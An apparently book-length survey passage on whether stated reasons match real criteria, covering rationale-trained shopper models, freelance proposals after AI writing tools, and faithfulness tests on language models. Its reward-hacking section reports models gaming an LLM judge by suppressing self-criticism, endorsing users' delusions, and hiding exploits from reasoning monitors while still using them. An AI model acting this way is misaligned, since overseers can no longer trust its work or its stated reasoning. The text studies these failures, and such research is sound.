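Models can also learn stock reasons by imitation, when nothing scores the reasons. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) studied models that predict shoppers' choices, such as whether someone will use a coupon. They trained one model on 104,000 examples in which a short first-person rationale came before the answer.

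Another model wrote rationales for this kind of training after being told what the shopper did. When the shopper hadn't acted, roughly half of its drafts cited a disqualifying condition that didn't apply to that shopper. The researchers removed these drafts by requiring every fact in a rationale to appear in the shopper's data. That filter removes invented facts, but a rationale can still cite a true fact that had little to do with the outcome.

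The trained model's rationales were repetitive. The three most common openings accounted for 19% of 2,000 rationales for a Southeast Asian grocer and 33% of 2,318 for a US grocery dataset. Many cited price sensitivity regardless of the shopper's profile. Most rationales also left out the strongest predictor. For the Southeast Asian grocer, this was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before, which 17% of rationales mentioned. For the US dataset, it was the campaign's track record, which 0.2% mentioned.

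The researchers could get a prediction from this model by reading the probability of "yes" directly, or by letting the model write a rationale first and then reading the probability.

| Setting | Method | Correlation with strongest predictor | Accuracy of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Direct | 0.72 | 72% |
| Southeast Asia | After rationale | 0.31 | 58% |
| United States | Direct | 0.79 | 79% |
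| United States | After rationale | 0.46 | 70% |

Ranking accuracy here means the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen shopper who used the coupon than to one who didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Writing a plausible story first seems to have made the model rely more on the story and less on the best evidence when making its prediction.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues recommend generating the prediction before the rationale. This protects the prediction but may make the rationale less faithful. The direct prediction closely follows the strongest predictor, which a rationale in the same style would usually leave out.

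It's less certain that imitation caused the repetition. The analysis of the rationales is correlational, and the researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which is known to make models' output less varied, may have contributed. When a model was trained on the US data without rationales, its three most common openings covered only 10% of the rationales it wrote, and the most common ones cited the campaign's track record. This suggests that the imitated rationales contributed to the repetition, although the two models' training data also differed in other ways.

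### Exploits that an auditor can read

Reinforcement learning stores what a model has learned in billions of weights, while a prompt optimiser stores it in written instructions, where an auditor may be able to read how the model exploits the scoring. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, applied both methods to the same model on three tasks with flawed scoring.

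In one task, Word Chain, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge read the entire response before deciding whether the links were valid, so honest self-criticism could lower the score. One optimised prompt told the model to state "Valid." confidently for each link and never to express doubt. With this prompt, 92% of responses contained no unqualified self-criticism. The judge's average score was 0.63, while a score that also rewarded genuine self-criticism averaged 0.24.

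*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of other kinds of work. Changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false approvals by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of nine judges.

Biddulph and Carroll tested how often another model could find the exploit by reading the optimised prompt or, after reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning. Among models that often exploited the judge in Word Chain, it found the exploit 93% of the time in prompts and 1% of the time in reasoning. The 93% figure is favourable to prompt optimisation because the researchers had told the optimiser to look for exploits. Without that instruction, it was 32% in a single run. The gap was also smaller on a task that rewarded agreeing with trusting users' delusions. On that task, a second judge model found the exploit in more of the reasoning, which would narrow the gap further.

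An auditor can also delete the suspicious instruction and run the model again, a test that is hard to perform on weights. When Biddulph and Carroll told an LLM editor exactly which exploit to remove from the Word Chain prompts, the exploit rate fell from 47% to 25%. When they gave it only a general definition of cheating, the rate fell to 43%. In the second case, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the user asked for a critique. An auditor therefore needs to see the task as well as the prompt.

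Prompt optimisation can help even when a developer prefers reinforcement learning, which scored higher on two of the three tasks. Biddulph and Carroll gave the optimiser a trained model's answers and scores, and used it to find instructions that would reproduce them. The resulting prompt is a readable guess at what the trained model learned. An auditor would still have to test this guess, because the prompt might achieve the same scores in a different way.

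The alternative is to monitor the trained model's reasoning and penalise any mention of an exploit. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in 2025 that a model penalised in this way can stop mentioning exploits in its reasoning but continue to use them.

Optimised prompts can hide exploits too, though Biddulph and Carroll rarely saw this. One prompt included an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience, though the prompt contained no instruction to do so. The three tasks also involved only simple exploits that need no reasoning, where prompts have the greatest advantage. Optimised prompts also need not mention an exploit that the model already uses. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own answers under any instructions, so the optimised prompts didn't mention self-criticism.

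## Job proposals on Freelancer.com before and after AI writing tools

On Freelancer.com, employers post short remote jobs, and freelancers apply by naming a price, called a bid, and writing a short proposal. The site ranks applicants mainly by their reputation there, and the employer chooses one or none of them. Both the freelancers who make the proposals and the employers who approve them are people.

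Employers on Freelancer.com used to favour tailored proposals, which respond to the details of the job. In April 2023 the site gave freelancers on its more expensive membership plans a button that writes a tailored proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers can't see who used it. A tailored proposal implies that the applicant has read the post and thought about it, but the button lets applicants send the kind of wording employers favoured without doing either.

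Researchers who study this market don't rely on employers' stated reasons. They infer the decision criteria from the applicants whom employers contacted and hired.

### Why effort made a proposal informative

Economists call an action a costly signal if it is worth the effort or expense mainly to people who have the quality an observer is looking for. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973.

Suppose a job would earn a freelancer $100 in profit, and a tailored proposal raises her chance of getting it by two percentage points. Tailoring is then worth $2 to her. If she understands the work, she can read the post and write a relevant reply in two minutes. At 50 cents a minute, this costs her $1, so she does it. Someone who barely understands the work needs six minutes, which costs $3, so he sends his standard text. A skilled freelancer who would make only $40 from the job is less keen, and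 she doesn't tailor either because her expected gain is only 80 cents. An employer who sees a tailored proposal can therefore reasonably infer that its writer is able and keen, even if the text contains nothing else of use.

If a button cuts the cost to five cents, all three send tailored proposals and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that giving applicants AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. AI might reduce mistakes, for example, if poor English had been hiding a good programmer's skill. The effect on a particular market therefore has to be measured.

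### What employers would pay for tailoring

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 freelancers. They had access to the site's internal records, including clicks, bids, proposals, hires and ratings.

An LLM judge measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job by scoring it 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the writer had read the post and understood the task. The other four were generic: relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. Scores on the job-specific criteria counted double, but were set to zero if the proposal was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the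 judge's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how the chance of being hired varied with the score, after accounting for the bid, reputation, speed of applying and country. They included only applications the employer had probably looked at. Since a lower bid also raises the chance of being hired, they could express the value of tailoring in dollars. The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period after late March 2024. A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread around their average.

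| Measure | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Increase in chance of a five-star completed job per point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Before ChatGPT, an applicant whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored than a rival's could bid about $26 more and have the same chance of being hired. After ChatGPT, that premium was 42% smaller. This drop understates the change in how employers treated a given proposal, because scores had also become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. The value of each point of tailoring fell from about $9.20 to $3.30.

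Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers valued the job-specific criteria, while the value they placed on the generic ones was indistinguishable from zero. Freelancers took an average of only about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. When the same freelancer spent twice as long, the score tended to be about 0.4 points higher. Time spent also predicted whether a hired freelancer finished the job with a five-star rating. Once the researchers accounted for time spent and differences in writing speed, tailoring no longer predicted the rating. Tailoring had been useful to employers because it was a visible sign of effort, which they couldn't observe directly.

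After AI writing tools arrived, the time a freelancer spent on a proposal still predicted five-star work almost as strongly as before, but a more tailored proposal was no longer a sign that more time had been spent on it. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower on tailoring.

These results are observational, since nobody sent employers the same application with and without tailoring. Ratings exist only for freelancers who got the job, and an employer who hired someone with a generic proposal may have seen some other merit in them. The measure also relies on an LLM judge, which might overrate text that a language model wrote. A separate study of the site, described below, found a similar decline by counting shared keywords, so bias in the judge is a less likely explanation for the main result.

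### What the simulated market assumes

The records don't contain a direct measure of ability. To estimate who loses when tailoring stops being informative, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. An applicant chooses a bid *b* and an effort *e* to maximise

*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 exp(*a*))

*P* is the chance of being hired, *c* is the applicant's cost of doing the job, and *a* is ability. The last term is the cost of writing the proposal, which the researchers assume is lower for more able people. They could estimate *P* from the records and then infer *c* and *a* from each applicant's bid and effort. If two applicants had the same to gain from extra effort and one put in twice as much effort as the other, her estimated exp(*a*) would be twice as large.

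Ability in this model is therefore whatever makes a freelancer willing to spend more time on an application than the expected earnings would otherwise justify. The link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that this includes skill at the job, but it could also include patience or a dislike of sending sloppy work. The model also implies that more than a quarter of applicants would have paid to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the value of building a reputation, which the model leaves out.

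They then simulated the same market with employers unable to learn anything from proposals. Employers hired applicants in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change was largest among freelancers with high costs, whose chance of being hired fell by 24% if they had high ability and rose by 39%, from a low starting point, if they had low ability. More able freelancers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price once they couldn't show that they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5% and freelancers' total gains by 4%, while employers' gains barely changed because they paid less for weaker work.

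These figures are for a hypothetical market in which tailoring has no value and nothing else has changed. In the real market, employers still paid $14.85 for tailoring in 2024, and they valued reputation more than before. The average winning bid fell by 4.6%, close to the simulated 5%, but this is weak support for the model because the average of all bids also fell and the number of applications per job more than doubled.

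### The site's own writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, results revised November 2026), Cui, Dias and Ye studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, the months around the launch of the site's AI writing tool. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post, giving rare words more weight.

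For their main comparison, Cui and colleagues use a difference-in-differences design. They subtract the change over time among the 14,395 freelancers without access to the tool from the change among the 3,853 with access, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. The two groups had similar tailoring and hiring rates beforehand, but those with access applied about nine times as often in the weeks they were active. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that any difference in its effect on the two groups had settled by the launch.

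Access to the AI writing tool raised the tailoring of proposals by 0.16 standard deviations. Many freelancers with access rarely used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had tailored their proposals least before the launch gained most. Those one standard deviation above average in earlier tailoring gained about half as much as the average freelancer.

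The benefit to applicants was less certain. Access to the AI writing tool raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5.2%, but this estimate didn't hold up in all of the researchers' checks. In their September 2025 draft, Cui and colleagues found that the gain faded after two months, even though proposals stayed more tailored.

Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.8% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers became negative. The drop appeared within the first month. This result has no comparison group, because every employer on the site was exposed to the new proposals. Some of the drop could be due to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in Galdin and Silbert's data the value of tailoring began to fall soon after ChatGPT came out.

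Only 16.8% of proposals after the launch came from the tool, but tailoring lost value in the others too. Freelancers who still read the job post and wrote their own proposals got less credit for it because employers couldn't tell their work from the tool's.

### Whether employers had been wrong

Before ChatGPT, tailoring predicted good work, so employers had a sound reason to favour it. This decline therefore does not show that they had been fooled all along. Tailoring became a poor criterion because AI tools let applicants do it with much less effort. The phrase "independently audited" in the earlier example also became a poor criterion once everybody had learned to write it.

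How quickly employers should have adjusted is harder to say. The 2025 draft contains a simple model in which AI adds a fixed amount *A* to the tailoring of a random share *p* of proposals. If *A* is measured in standard deviations of ordinary proposals, the slope of the straight line that best predicts ability from tailoring shrinks to

1 / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*A*²)

of its former size. With the measured values, *p* = 0.168 and *A* = 1.31, that is 81%, a fall of only 19%. Even if half of all proposals had received this much help, the fall would be 30%. Employers' response to tailoring fell by more than half. They may have overreacted, but they may also have been right. The model gives every user the same boost, while the real tool helped weak proposals most and so erased more of the difference between applicants.

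By 2024 employers may instead have been overvaluing tailored proposals. They still paid extra for tailoring, although it no longer predicted five-star work among the freelancers Galdin and Silbert could observe.

### What employers used instead

Work history was the clearest replacement. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22% after the launch. Galdin and Silbert's dollar figures for reputation suggest the same shift, although longer lists of applicants could also have made employers rely more on the site's ranking. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes.

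Employers did not become noticeably more sensitive to price. Galdin and Silbert found that a given increase in a bid reduced the chance of being hired by almost the same amount before and after AI writing tools, and Cui and colleagues found no change in bids or wages. Neither study measured whether employers gave applicants more tests. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening that applicants can't game with AI, or short trial hires that let employers judge the work.

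Reputation is harder to fake than a paragraph of text, but newcomers have none. Between Galdin and Silbert's two periods, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%, while employers were giving more weight to past work. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring or of completed jobs, but jobs could still have shifted from able newcomers to established freelancers.

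Experienced employers reduced the weight they gave to tailoring more than inexperienced ones did. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers knew the usual applicants and noticed the change sooner. The 2025 draft also raised the possibility that employers had learned to recognise AI-written proposals, but evidence from recruiters elsewhere makes this less likely.

### Recruiters who know that applicants used AI

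*Labor Market Signals*, a paper by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues that the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, reports two experiments on cover letters. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, and a random half could use ChatGPT. Company recruiters who didn't know about this rated the ChatGPT group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The letters improved mostly in their openings and closings. The recruiters chose whom to interview mainly based on clarity and the section about motivation, neither of which clearly improved, and the students with ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to be offered an interview.

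This contrasts with Freelancer.com. A writing tool can raise a text's overall grade without affecting the parts that decide the outcome. The researchers also had ChatGPT grade the letters without telling it which ones it had helped write, and it gave higher scores to the ones it had helped with. A company that used ChatGPT to screen letters might therefore have favored ChatGPT's phrasing.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each rated five letters from the first experiment. One group received no information about AI, another learned that some applicants had used ChatGPT, and a third learned exactly which ones had. Recruiters in the second group guessed correctly whether an applicant had used ChatGPT 49% of the time, no better than chance.

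Recruiters who knew which letters were written without AI rated the strong ones higher than recruiters who knew only that some applicants had used it, and they didn't mark down the ChatGPT letters. Abbas Nejad and colleagues interpret this as a reward for good human writing. But recruiters who had heard nothing about AI rated the strong human letters about as high as the fully informed recruiters did. Only those who knew that some unidentified applicants had used AI rated these letters lower, and they were somewhat less inclined to interview the writers. General suspicion seems to have hurt good writers, and identifying their letters seems to have removed that suspicion. The experiment included only two strong human letters and two strong ChatGPT letters, so quirks of those four could explain much of the result.

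If employers on Freelancer.com were equally unable to spot AI writing, they could discount it only by giving less weight to tailoring in every proposal. This would explain why freelancers who didn't use the tool also lost out.

### How far this resembles training against a judge

When tailored proposals spread, as when models learned empty phrases in training runs, it became easier to produce the wording that won approval than to have the quality it used to indicate. The people or models with the least to offer apart from that wording had the most to gain from using it.

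The wording spread differently here because freelancers had no single judge to satisfy. Galdin and Silbert's later sample alone had about 16,000 employers, each with their own tastes, and fewer than one application in a hundred won a job, so individual freelancers got very little feedback about which phrases worked. Tailoring spread because a tool made it easy, and neither study reports that the site trained the tool on hiring results.

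Employers on Freelancer.com could also change their minds, whereas the judge in Wahi's contract-review system rewarded the same preamble every time because nothing in the loop altered its standards. Tailoring began to lose value within a month of the tool's launch, so the advantage of using the tool shrank as more people used it. A developer could imitate this adaptation by regularly replacing or retraining the judge, but would need some independent measure of good work, as employers have when they see the finished job. Adaptation also does harm that a change in one model's score doesn't capture. When employers stopped trusting tailored proposals, freelancers who had put in the effort lost one of the few ways to show it.

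## Experiments that compare models' stated criteria with their choices

A researcher can ask a language model to make a decision and explain it, then change the case and ask again in a fresh conversation, thousands of times if necessary. Researchers who studied Freelancer.com couldn't show an employer the same proposal twice with one sentence changed, or ask for a reason after every hire. The difficult parts of experiments with models are choosing what to change and working out what a faithful explanation would have mentioned.

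### Planted hints

In the best-known test, published by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, the researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different answer. If the answer changes, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the cue. In a summary of their own work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example cue "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X". If the model switches to X and its explanation discusses only the merits of X, the explanation has left out a decision criterion.

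In this test, the researcher plants a cue and so knows one of the model's criteria for certain. The test revealed many unfaithful explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used planted cues again to test models that reason at length before they answer.

The test is informative only if the cue changes enough of the model's answers. Suppose a cue changes 200 of a model's 1,000 answers, and 150 of the 200 explanations don't mention it. The researcher can report that 75% of those explanations were unfaithful. If the cue changes only four of a newer model's answers, and three of the four explanations omit it, the rate is still 75%, but four cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

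Newer models stopped following the cues. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 reliably ignored them, and Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores a professor's supposed opinion is harder to mislead, but its explanations may still omit the factors that do change its answers.

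### Names on résumés

A tester can also vary a feature that real cases contain. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real résumés from IT workers and decide whom to interview. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and included one of four warnings against discrimination in every prompt.

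The warnings worked in simple prompts, where the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever there was a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

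Researchers testing models on résumé screening searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it, and found none. Their most direct check used Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed, and none of the reasoning for those résumés mentioned that signal.

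Some of the 63 flips may be due to chance, since almost any edit can change a close decision. But chance flips would tend to cancel out, and these left a ten-point gap in one direction. It is less surprising that the models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender, because the prompts had told them not to consider either. Mentioning one would have shown that a model had broken that instruction.

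Karvonen and Marks also tested the cause by editing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They compared activations for text about different groups and used the average differences to define a "direction" for race and another for gender. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint along those directions. This shrank the gaps to less than 2.5 points without any change to the résumé. The edit also worked when résumés signalled race only through the alumni network of a historically Black college. This is good evidence that information about race and gender was driving the decisions. However, Karvonen and Marks could edit only open models and had checked the reasoning of commercial ones, so the two findings concern different systems.

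The same design suits any decision that a tester can repeat with one detail changed, including pairs of mortgage applications.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues devised a prediction test that measures how much useful information an explanation contains. Experiments that plant hints or change names can reveal an omission, but they don't measure this.

In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a second real patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features. Five other models predict how the first model will answer for the second patient, once without seeing the first model's explanation and once after seeing it. The first model then answers for the second patient, and the researchers score the predictions against that answer.

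Explanations can't help much if the predictors are already nearly perfect, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

*A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is their accuracy with it. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG was about 35%.

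The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Scores ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. Very small models had the least informative explanations, but larger models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%.

An explanation could help a predictor just by indicating which symptoms usually matter, even if it doesn't describe how the model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

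| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations were always better, even when a stronger model wrote the substitute. They interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the differences are small, since an outsider who knew only the case and the answer could provide 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the kind of general theory that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers relied on.

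The average NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% on the diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. One Gemma 3 model scored −30% on those dilemmas, which means predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, without mentioning gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in the same way.

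Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if it left all five predictors wrong. Such explanations made up about 15% of the total for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The label may be too harsh for some of them, because the count can include hard cases that every predictor would have gotten wrong even without the explanation. Inconsistent answers from the model being explained also limit how much any explanation can help predictors. For one large Qwen model, a predictor that knew its most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78%.

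When the models predicted a person's income, these failures were more common if the two cases differed in education, but not if they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to explain technical judgments and weren't concealing social bias. This doesn't contradict the résumé results, because a change of race can mislead a predictor only if it changes the model's answer, and it may rarely have done so in the income task.

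### Criteria declared in advance

A model can also state its criteria before it sees any cases. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes such an audit for university admissions and loan defaults. The auditors first ask a model for a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For loan defaults, the graph might have arrows from income and existing debt but none from the applicant's phone number.

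The auditors then ask the model for predictions in new prompts that don't include the graph. They change details that the graph treats as irrelevant and check whether the predictions stay stable. They also check whether the model uses information that became available only after the outcome.

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30%, and repeated runs give between 28% and 32%. If a new phone number raises the estimate to 41%, the model has departed from its stated criteria. The same is true if the estimate jumps when the file includes a debt collector's letter sent after the default.

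The graphs were often clear enough to test, but the models' predictions frequently violated them. Inaccurate predictions, unstable graphs and random variation between runs didn't fully explain the violations, and reminding the models of their graphs didn't solve the problem.

*Before Normative and Moral Alignment* argues that we should treat such a graph as a public contract, which need not be a true account of the world or of the model's internal computation. If a model follows a biased graph, critics can challenge the graph. If the model doesn't follow its graph, then even if the graph looks fair, criticising or correcting it achieves nothing.

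This applies the view that a stated reason is a commitment others can enforce. But the two checks can only detect a model using a factor it shouldn't, so a model that declared income important and then ignored it would pass both. A general list of causes also doesn't show a particular applicant which of them led to a refusal.

### Criteria inferred from past choices

An observer can instead infer a model's criteria from its decisions before considering what the model says, much as Galdin and Silbert did with employers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so neither was clearly better overall. The model chose one and said which attribute mattered most.

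For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ β*d*

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A. For each attribute, *d* is how many levels A is above B, β is the weight inferred from the model's choices, and β*d* is the attribute's contribution. The inferred driver is the attribute whose contribution most favors the option the formula predicts. The table shows an example with invented weights and β₀ set to zero.

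| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | *d* | β | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Safety | Low | High | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Durability | High | Low | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Adherence | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.4, which gives drug A a 60% chance of being chosen. Efficacy contributed the most, so it is the inferred driver. If the model picks drug A and names durability as the driver, Freedman and Toni count a mismatch, even though durability contributed almost as much.

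On 100 new problems per topic, the fitted formulas predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. In 61.0% of cases, the models named the attribute inferred to drive their choices. In a version of the drug task that included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. The models nearly always gave a sensible reason, but often not the one that best explained their choices.

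The 61.0% match rate includes cases where the formula predicts the wrong option. In those cases, the driver it infers favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible self-report is unlikely to match it. Excluding them could raise the match rate to as much as 76%. But self-reports can also easily match by chance, because the chosen option usually beats the other on only one to three attributes. If the ratings were drawn evenly and models preferred the option with more advantages, naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match about 60% of the time.

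Near-ties between the top two contributions explain many of the mismatches. Freedman and Toni also inferred drivers for the option that each model chose. The stated and inferred drivers differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11% of the time where they were furthest apart.

A counterfactual test provides more convincing evidence. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two drivers differed and removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the stated driver changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore better than the model's own report at identifying what the choice depended on, although the stated driver also affected many choices.

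Letting models reason before answering didn't reliably improve their match rates. It raised GPT-5 nano's rate on public policy problems from 55% to 75%, but the reasoning version of a Ministral model scored 46%, compared with 66% for the standard version.

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) fits a similar formula to the weights that a model reports for its own reasons. It varies those weights around a single case and estimates how closely the model's prediction follows them. The results broadly agreed with human judgments of the explanations' quality. This is encouraging, but the agreement could reflect how plausible the explanations sound as well as how faithfully they describe the model's actual criteria.

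### Supplying the missing fact

When a model gives a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option, a tester can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with six open models. Each model read a question and short profiles of several possible answers, picked one, and then named the rival it had ruled out and the information missing from that rival's profile.

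Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It picked one of them, and its stated reason for rejecting a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a false sentence to that profile, adapted from another film's, saying that the director had died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The new answer was worse, since the question wasn't about that film, but the switch showed that the stated reason had described something that could change the model's choice.

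Adding any sentence might have had the same effect, so Rastogi used several controls. One added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. Rastogi also added both sentences, in separate runs, to an option the model had never mentioned. Finally, the models answered again with nothing changed and repeated their original choice in all 1,264 cases.

In the first group of three models, with four options per question, Rastogi compared the effects of adding the missing fact and adding the irrelevant sentence to the rejected rival. In 25 cases only the missing fact moved the choice to that rival, and in 7 cases only the irrelevant sentence did, which gives an odds ratio of 3.57 (25/7). The result remained significant when Rastogi left out any one of the three models.

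The ratio makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the two sentences had the same result in nearly 350 of about 380 cases. Supplying the fact cited as missing therefore seldom determined the result. This doesn't prove that most of the objections were irrelevant, because a rival may have had other faults that would also have ruled it out. In about 32% of the specific rejections, though, the objection was false because the profile already contained the fact cited as missing.

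Rastogi made twelve comparisons across three sets of runs. One or two of that many could look significant by chance, so the analysis used a correction that requires stronger evidence. Four comparisons remained significant, but each has a weakness.

| Comparison | Options per question | Cases for and against | Odds ratio | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected rival | 4 | 25 and 7 | 3.57 | Weaker when the two sentences were similarly fluent |
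| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 6 | 22 and 5 | 4.40 | Not significant without the Mistral model |
| Missing fact, at the rival against the unmentioned option | 6 | 51 and 25 | 2.04 | Fails when rejections that merely ranked the rival lower are left out |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rival against the unmentioned option | 6 | 36 and 9 | 4.00 | Shows an effect of placement, not content |

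Rastogi designed the study mainly to test the effect of adding the missing fact to an option the model hadn't mentioned, in choices among four options. If a missing date of death is a criterion, supplying one should help any option that lacks it, including one the model never discussed. The result was in that direction, with 17 cases for and 6 against, but it wasn't significant after the correction. So few choices changed that a real effect would have been hard to confirm. In a second group of three models, none of the comparisons was significant after the correction, and each included 16 to 33 cases.

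The strongest evidence was that placement mattered. An irrelevant sentence shifted the choice more when it was added to the rejected rival than to the unmentioned option. The rival is usually the model's second choice, and before any edit the models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned option. Any small change may therefore have been enough to switch the choice to the rival, but Rastogi couldn't confirm this. Without the controls, a tester who added the missing fact only to the rejected rival would have attributed some of these switches to the stated reason.

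### Mismatches created by the measurement

The number of comparisons that passed also depended on the program Rastogi used to read the models' choices from their written answers. An early version recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the answers that could be checked, because models often name both options. With that error, six comparisons would have passed instead of four.

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found a larger error of this kind. Language models played Texas Hold'em poker and wrote out their reasoning before each move. Wang first used a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and treated the last one as the model's conclusion. By this measure, the conclusion contradicted the move 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

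Most of this apparent inconsistency arose because the program misread the models' text. A model might write "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program could record a call. When the models had to state their decision on a separate, labelled line, the inconsistency rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Researchers who infer a model's conclusion from free-form text can therefore mistake their own reading errors for unfaithfulness.

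The low rates don't show that the decisions followed from the reasoning, because the labelled decision came just before the move and a model only had to repeat a word it had recently written. Wang also tested this link by requiring models to write their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they had to pay to continue (the pot odds), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five points above them, and otherwise call.

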